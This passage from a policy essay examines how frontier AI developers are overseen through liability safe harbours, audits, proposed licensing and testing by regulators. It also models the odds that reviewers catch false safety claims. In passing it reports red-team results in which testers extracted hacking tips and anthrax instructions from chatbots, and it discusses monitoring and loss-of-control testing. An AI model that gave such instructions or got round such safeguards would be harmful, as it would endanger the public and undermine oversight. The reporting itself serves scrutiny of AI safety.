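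A company with a suitable protocol could also have qualified under SB 3444 by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate its models. The agreement had to allow the government to release information about its evaluations of public models, which CAISI has not promised to do under its existing agreements. That would have been a useful incentive, but the company would have qualified by signing the agreement, regardless of what the testers later found.

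OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded it from the largest claims it could face. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the company said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic would have had the same protection, but it called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a rival bill on safety plans and incident reports. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that when a company does something highly dangerous, liability typically doesn't depend on its state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case.

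The threshold might also have had the odd effect of shielding a developer from an ordinary negligence claim if its carelessness killed 500 people, but not if it killed 50.

SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 after missing a series of deadlines. The Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), lists no vote and no later action. The RISE Act was still in committee in the version that Policy Soup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* summarises. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

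There is still something to be said for safe harbours, because ordinary liability can punish a company for knowing too much. A developer that writes "Heron sometimes confuses children's doses with adults'" has created evidence for the next person who sues it. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm that expects its own findings to cost it money prefers not to look. The RISE Act would make disclosing the flaw a condition of protection, and a doctor who reads the warning can check the dose. (The developer would have 30 days to publish a newly discovered flaw, which is a long time for a hospital.)

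This reasoning doesn't apply to SB 3444. People can't protect themselves from an engineered disease by reading a developer's transparency report. For that kind of harm, the documents help only if they change what the company does, and the bill included no test of whether they had. Krieger, Best and Edelman found that judges inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of an employer's procedures, and SB 3444 would have written a similar inference into law.

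### What an auditor could vouch for

Audits assume that a company's documents need checking before anyone relies on them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors use confidential information to verify what frontier developers claim about safety and security. The auditors would also judge the company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Audits would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm before any customer has used it.

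Audits differ in how much they can establish, and readers often can't tell which kind they are looking at. Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the highest level anyone had reached by January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. In Heron's case, they might confirm that the filters on the version the company gave them resisted the attacks they tried. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's claims and assess risks across the organisation. They might then be able to report whether anyone was watching the monitors on Sunday night, and whether the twelve missed conversations reached the people who signed off.

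At AAL-3 the auditor takes still less on trust. At AAL-4 an auditor can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it about anything that matters to the conclusion. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A company that fully met the recommendation could therefore still mislead its auditor, as two Boeing pilots misled the FAA, but the levels would require the audit report to state this possibility. METR acknowledged a similar limitation of its first review of Anthropic, but a reader who saw only that METR "agreed" with the company would have missed it.

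Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* of July 2026 is the first law in the country to require audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. It adopts some of the conditions that Brundage and colleagues wanted. OpenAI endorsed the law, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

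| Condition | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Illinois law, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Auditors disclose financial ties, and somebody urgently explores ways to make them less dependent on the companies they audit | The company may pay the auditor, but not according to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other |
| Choice of auditor | Standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable one | The company chooses, subject to a test of competence |
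| Changing jobs | A waiting period for moves between companies and auditors, in both directions | No waiting period in the audit provisions |
| Access | Model internals, training, use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the level of assurance | Everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents, though the company may restrict note-taking and insist on reading at its offices |
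| Timing | Regular deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes, and continuous monitoring | Once a year |

The Illinois auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls. The assessment includes whether the senior people responsible have real authority, which is close to Braithwaite's question about who can say no. State officials will see less than the auditor, because the act has the company send them a redacted copy of the report, and even if they specifically request the report, they receive a version with redactions. National Law Review, however, described them as receiving the full reports. A company may choose to comply through a federal law instead only if that law requires equivalent audits. SB 3444, by contrast, would have stopped applying once an overlapping federal law existed.

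An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. A yearly report has no such mechanism, so a customer in November may be relying on a January audit of a model the company has since retrained twice.

The proposal's contributors come from dozens of organisations, some of which could gain work or influence from it. These include METR and Apollo Research, which test models, and the AI Underwriting Company. The proposal calls for a body separate from the auditors, with government-approved standards, to supervise them and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, as a public board in the United States oversees the accountants who audit listed companies. It also calls for a safe harbour for auditors and researchers who test models in good faith, but warns against creating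 a gap in liability.

### Auditors on the company's payroll

A company pays its internal audit department to check everyone else and report directly to the board. Listed companies and banks normally have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that frontier developers had this kind of check on their whole organisation, as opposed to their models. Its proposal is meant partly to help companies meet the EU Code's requirement that someone give the board assurance about risk management.

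They divide the work into three layers.

| Layer | What the auditors examine | How fast the findings age | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous capabilities are sound and filters work under attack | Fast, as attackers find new methods | High |
| Systems | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, how warnings travel upwards, who can overrule whom | Slowest | Low |

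The cheapest layer of auditing might have helped OpenAI most in the summer of 2026. The leaders who handled the later server crash had not heard what the company's on-call staff saw on 27 June. An auditor without expertise in machine learning could have asked beforehand who had the authority to pause a test and who had to be told about an alert.

Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company hires outside specialists. The executive can see secrets that the company would not send to another firm, while the specialists bring some independence. How often the team should report is harder to settle. The paper cites a pace of one major model release about every 110 days, so three new models would come out between annual reports. But frequent audits take up the time of the safety staff who are supposed to test those models.

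An outside reviewer could safely use an internal audit as a guide to where to look. The audit plan would show which parts of the company nobody had examined. The findings would give dates, names and log locations that the reviewer could check. A list of problems that management had promised to fix and hadn't would be especially useful. The reviewer should be more cautious about the audit's conclusions. A finding that Heron's filters work may be out of date within weeks, so the reviewer should repeat the test. A finding that the safety committee is independent will last longer, but it comes from someone whose career may depend on the people being judged. Many of Boeing's unit members reported pressure from the company even though they also had a formal duty to the regulator.

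The company benefits mostly because its board learns of problems early. But an internal audit also creates a written record of those problems, which a prosecutor can demand. A legislature that wanted candid audits could give that record limited protection. This would be narrower than the protection in SB 3444, because it would cover the audit record and not liability for harm the company caused.

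### Evaluators inside the company and a power to block

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the US should go beyond audits and regulate frontier models roughly as the FAA regulates aircraft. Every model above a threshold of computing power would undergo tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the results were bad enough. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The comparison with the FAA is imperfect because the FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certifying. Authorised testers would work for someone other than the developer, though the essay leaves open who would pay them.

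Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a stricter law (summarized in full in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). The power to block would now cover training and internal use as well as release. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. They would also have to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, an arrangement modeled on bank supervision.

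A resident evaluator differs from a visiting auditor mainly in how soon they can notice a problem. A resident evaluator at OpenAI could have read the 27 June alert that afternoon and asked why the test was still running, whereas an annual auditor might have found it in a log the following spring. When the European Commission evaluates a model, it can already demand the same access that employees have, but it must first decide to start an evaluation.

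The law would also slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could use a much more capable model to advance the next generation only for safety work. An agency, perhaps CAISI, could extend this period. It would also set capability thresholds and could stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no figures for these thresholds. Having an agency set them would be a large change, because companies mostly set their own thresholds in California and Europe.

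Under this plan, a company would show its evidence to the evaluators and the agency in return for permission to continue, but it would not get immunity. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes passages in which Amodei wrote that complying with AI law should not protect a company that fails to take reasonable care, and that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

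Anthropic would also gain from such a law in less obvious ways. It blamed competition when it weakened its own safety policy in February, and a law that bound every frontier developer would remove much of that pressure. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the plan includes a "clear procedure" for blocking models. Anthropic would benefit from this because it lost Fable 5 in June because of a letter that gave no technical reasons. But the agency could stop Anthropic's most valuable projects, and the company had just sold shares to the public.

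Anthropic has started to apply parts of the plan to itself. In one trial, it will wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the state of the art before using it in research on the next generation's capabilities. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. According to Diario TI, he describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

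### Objections from both directions

David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump who had defended the order against Fable 5, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The charge is that a leading company writes rules that suit it and burden its competitors. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) had made a longer version of this argument against an earlier essay by Amodei, saying that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers can. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, have a milder version of the same worry. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they support more transparency and a better-equipped government, but want to avoid a new regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies.

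Amodei responds that the law would apply only to frontier companies. This answers the objection for small firms, but less fully for a company trying to join the leaders, which would take on the full cost just as it became a threat to them. There is also a real risk that Anthropic would influence the standards, since it already helps draft the scale for jailbreaks and has more experience than most companies of hosting evaluators. But the proposal would expose Anthropic to lawsuits and to having its training stopped, which a company seeking a lenient regulator would not usually request. Whether the rules favoured Anthropic would depend on who set the thresholds and who employed the evaluators, and the outline specifies neither.

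Other critics think the plan does too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, Representative Ro Khanna demanded criminal as well as civil liability for developers, and Representative Ted Lieu pointed out that outside evaluators would have limited effect if a company could not control its models. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz notes that the essay doesn't explain that belief.

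Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that it would bind a company that wanted to evade it. He can't see how to specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* alongside it, as OpenAI did with its two documents. He had hoped that resident evaluators would be part of the solution, but he reports that the companies have stopped short of giving them fully employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. A statute could require that access, which a voluntary arrangement leaves to the company's discretion.

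Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic control of both houses of Congress from January 2027 makes legislation more likely. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 senators required to get past a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is achievable. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House would have to vote against Trump, who has opposed binding rules. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of incidents to Congress. These would give outsiders more information but no power to stop a release.

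## What the reviewing bodies have the staff, time and access to check

Legal power and technical capacity mostly belong to different bodies. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff but cannot order a company to do anything. The European AI Office can have a model withdrawn, but in late July 2026 fewer than 40 of its staff worked on the most capable models. California can sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but it has not published how many people, if any, read the frameworks.

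### Staff and budgets

| Body | Staff for frontier models | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 or 37 in the responsible unit, July 2026 (about 145 in the whole office) | No separate public figure |
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff, mid-2026 | £66 million, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| CAISI (US) | No official figure; less than a third of AISI's staff, July 2026 | $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million with a loan, in the 2026 financial year |
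| California's emergency services office | No public figure | No public figure |
| California's attorney general | No public figure for SB 53 | No public figure for SB 53 |
| New York's new office | No public figure; the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No public figure |

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the European unit, and *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, from the Croatian site tportal, reports 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. AP may be describing the same team, but if the 38 were new recruits, the unit has roughly doubled.

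The unit has had trouble hiring and had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, attributes the slow recruitment to rigid EU pay scales and reports that the work will probably need more than 150 people.

Comparisons of CAISI's and AISI's budgets depend on whether they include the loan. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) counts only the $10 million from Congress and puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan and puts AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's. CAISI probably has a few dozen staff at most, and its careers page on the website of NIST, its parent agency, describes its teams only as "small".

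The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to run basic tests and $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that made automated hacking an urgent concern. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the real need is closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

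In the autumn, the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 8 November, the center still had no permanent head.

Someone may be doing this work in California and New York despite the gaps in the table. An attorney general can assign lawyers to a case and hire experts for it. But reading a dozen frameworks and the quarterly risk summaries is continuous work that requires people who would notice if a number looked wrong.

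### Time and access before a release

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. Its company survey, which five of them answered, provides the best recent comparison of outside testing. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had commissioned no outside tests of its leading model before release.

Two companies disclosed the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester. Both chose "more than two weeks" although "more than three" was also an option, so neither had given any tester the 20 business days (about four weeks) that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most tests.

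The survey also asked about five levels of access. At the lowest, testers use the same filtered model as the public. At the second, the company turns the filters off. At the third, testers get a "helpful-only" model, which the company has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. At the fourth, they can train the model further, and at the fifth, they can examine its internal workings.

OpenAI and Meta had given at least one tester the third level of access, and Google DeepMind the second. A model without filters may still refuse a dangerous task, and the tester may then be unable to tell whether the model could have done it. None of these companies had given any tester the fourth or fifth level. This leaves a gap in the tests, because a thief who stole the weights could train the model further.

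OpenAI gave the most detail. For GPT-5.5, released in the spring, outside testers received early versions and the final launch candidates, and those who needed the model's written reasoning could see it. AISI also received prototype safeguards, the design of the monitoring system and the reasoning of the models that do the monitoring. This access, which an ordinary attacker would not have, let AISI look for weaknesses more efficiently. METR chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity while working on a longer assessment at OpenAI.

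It is less clear how much the AI Security Institute (AISI) knows about how companies train their models. According to its website, AISI staff have "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both accounts could be right if companies show AISI their safeguards but not their training methods.

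The reviews described in earlier sections varied a good deal in length and depth.

| Review in 2026 | Time | What the reviewers received |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's attack on Fable 5's safeguards | Compressed; partial results within hours and after about two days | The launch version |
| US officials' review of GPT-5.6 | About a month before the limited launch | Not public |
| METR's study of the Hugging Face break-in | Six days at OpenAI's offices | About 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning, but not OpenAI's own investigation |
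| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic | About 11 weeks | Internal data and staff interviews |

METR, a private nonprofit that the companies invited in, had the deepest known access, and neither of its two reviews checked a particular release. AP reports that the European Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, though the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interviews. There is no public sign that AISI or CAISI interviews staff as METR did.

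A short test can still find serious problems. AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. But a safety case usually claims that attackers cannot get past the safeguards, and a tester's two weeks of failed attempts support that claim only modestly.

Computing power also limits the tests. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". In one attack that The New York Times watched, AISI's algorithm sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts before the chatbot gave instructions for making anthrax. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta let outside testers send more such queries than ordinary customers can, but still capped the number.

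Testing can also finish too late to affect a company's decisions, or cover a slightly different model from the one released. One company said that outside testers finished only after its own staff were widely using the model, so the results could not have influenced the decision to give them access. Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last safety tests and did not mention them in the summary it published with the model. Three other companies said they released the same version they last tested.

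### The odds of checking a wrong claim

Suppose the safety case for Heron rests on 40 claims, and two of them are wrong. A reviewer has time to reproduce five, chosen at random.

The first wrong claim escapes if it is one of the 35 that the reviewer does not check, which has a probability of 35/40. If it escapes, 39 claims remain where the second could be, and 34 of those are unchecked. The probability that both escape is therefore

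35/40 × 34/39 = 1,190/1,560 ≈ 0.763.

The reviewer includes at least one wrong claim in about 24 per cent of cases (1 − 0.763 = 0.237).

If the reviewer has the staff to reproduce 20 claims, the probability that both errors escape falls to

20/40 × 19/39 = 380/1,560 ≈ 0.244.

Four times as much work roughly triples the chance of including at least one of the two errors, to about 76 per cent, but the reviewer still misses both about a quarter of the time.

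Choosing more carefully which claims to check can achieve as much as hiring more people. For example, a reviewer could list the ten riskiest claims, then reproduce five of them chosen at random.

| How reviewers choose | Chance of including a wrong claim |
|---|---|
| Five of the 40 at random | 24 per cent |
| Twenty of the 40 at random | 76 per cent |
| Five from a shortlist that contains both wrong claims | 78 per cent |
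| Five from a shortlist that contains one of them | 50 per cent |
| Five from a shortlist that contains neither | 0 |
| Four separate groups, each choosing five of the 40 at random | 66 per cent |

Five checks from a good shortlist do slightly better than 20 random ones, with a 22 per cent chance (5/10 × 4/9) of missing both errors. If the shortlist is bad, the reviewer would have done better to choose at random. The FAA's shortlist for the 737 MAX was bad because it depended on what Boeing disclosed.

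News can also distort a reviewer's choice of which claims to check. After the summer's break-ins, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission should resist putting all its supervisory resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. A sensible reviewer would therefore keep one or two of the five checks for claims that nobody thinks are risky.

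Publication lets other groups check the claims with little extra work for the agency. In the table's last row, each group has a 0.763 probability of missing both errors. If four groups choose claims independently, the probability that they all miss both is 0.763⁴, or about 34 per cent, which leaves a 66 per cent chance that at least one group finds an error. If the groups agreed to check different claims, they would cover 20 between them and raise that chance to 76 per cent.

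But companies cannot safely publish everything. If both errors are in the tests for biological weapons, and Heron's developer has good reason to withhold those tests, outside groups won't find the errors, however many groups there are. An agency with access to secret material should therefore spend more of its time on the claims that the public can't check.

It also helps if the agency publishes its findings, so that others do not repeat its work. In June, *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, asked the White House about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. AP found in November that CAISI had stopped. OpenAI said its system card for GPT-5.5 had included some of CAISI's findings. According to Transformer, the later cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

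The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that retesting a wrong claim always exposes the error. A reviewer who repeats a weak test may get the same wrong answer. If each check exposes an error only half the time, the reviewer with five random checks has about a 12 per cent chance of finding one, not 24. A bigger testing budget can therefore help even if the number of claims checked stays the same.

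The calculation also treats all claims as equally important and equally easy to check, although an official can read a memo in ten minutes and an attack on a filter may take a month. It also leaves out claims that the company should have made but didn't. Heron's original safety case, for example, had no claim about theft.

It may be too pessimistic in one respect, because errors often have a common cause, such as a faulty scoring program. Finding the fault behind one wrong claim may lead the reviewer to other wrong claims.

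### Reliance on companies and politicians

AISI and CAISI can test models only if companies let them, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. The AI Office can demand access, but it still depends on companies to set it up and explain their systems.

Even generous public funding does not remove this dependence. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, but a closed model normally runs on its developer's computers, so testers must work within the developer's limits. OpenAI gives outside assessors free use of its models when they need it. It does not consider this a financial incentive and lists AISI, CAISI and METR as having no financial ties to it. That is reasonable, since a government should not have to pay a company to find its mistakes, but the company decides how much testing to support.

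In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a new government laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The government is putting £100 million into the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits give the government a reason to stay on good terms with two of the companies whose models it tests, although the lab is separate from AISI and nothing suggests that the credits have affected any test.

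In the United States, IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could help pay for some of CAISI's work. IFP wants Congress to keep funding the core work. An agency that took industry money for its tests would need separate public funding for its core work.

The agencies also recruit from the companies. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became AISI's vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at CAISI, previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI. People who have built these systems know where they tend to fail, and an agency without them would probably write worse shortlists. But these recruits may be judging former colleagues or hoping to return to the industry.

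The best-documented safeguards against conflicts of interest are financial. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The New York Times reports that the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, so avoiding the conflict was expensive. Collin Burns also gave up his Anthropic shares for a role at CAISI, which he held briefly.

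Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for auditors. Applying these to government testers would reduce the temptation to please a future employer but would also make recruitment harder. AISI pays employees below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a "tour of duty". A long waiting period could deter such people from joining.

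AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, which suggests that its dependence on companies has not made it timid. However, it shares much of its research only with companies and certain government agencies.

CAISI's problem seems more political than commercial. Transformer reports that CAISI tested Mythos and Fable days before the government took them offline, but that its results had little influence on that decision. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to the heads of the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

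The move could get CAISI's results to the people who decide, but it could also make it harder for testers to report findings those people don't want to hear.

### Whether a small body can deter

A regulator does not have to check everything. Most tax offices audit few returns, but people know that filing a false one can be expensive. On this view, 36 people in Brussels may be enough if they choose their targets well and punish companies that mislead them.

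This is more plausible because there are few frontier developers. The AI Office sent its August safety questions to about ten companies, so it has three or four people for each. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI argues that regulators should concentrate on the few most capable developers and not wait for a major incident. She expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

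Deterrence depends on the size of the penalty as well as the odds of detection. Suppose Heron's developer has a turnover of €20 billion, and a reviewer who finds a wrong claim can always prove a violation and win the maximum fine for it, which in the EU would be €600 million. With only five random checks, the expected penalty would be about €142 million, enough to pay for a lot of careful testing.

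At California's limit of $1 million per violation, five random checks produce an expected penalty of about $237,000, and 20 produce about $756,000. Neither would matter much to a company of that size. More reviewers would help California find errors but do little to deter them unless the state could prove many violations or use its older laws. AISI and CAISI cannot fine anyone, so their checks would deter a company only if it feared publicity or another agency's response.

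The European figure is also only as reliable as the threat of enforcement behind it. Four months without a fine is not long for a legal investigation, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement. Companies will probably judge the threat by the first case in which the AI Office catches a false statement.

A believable threat gives a company reason not to lie and to check its claims before filing them. It cannot make the company correct a mistake that its own careful tests would miss. Someone outside the company has to run a different test to find those mistakes.

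Punishing false statements can also encourage developers to write vague ones, and SB 53 may have this effect. If Heron's developer writes only that its monitoring is "appropriate", the AI Office has no figure to reproduce. Before a small regulator can rely on deterrence, it has to require specific claims and reject reports that lack them.
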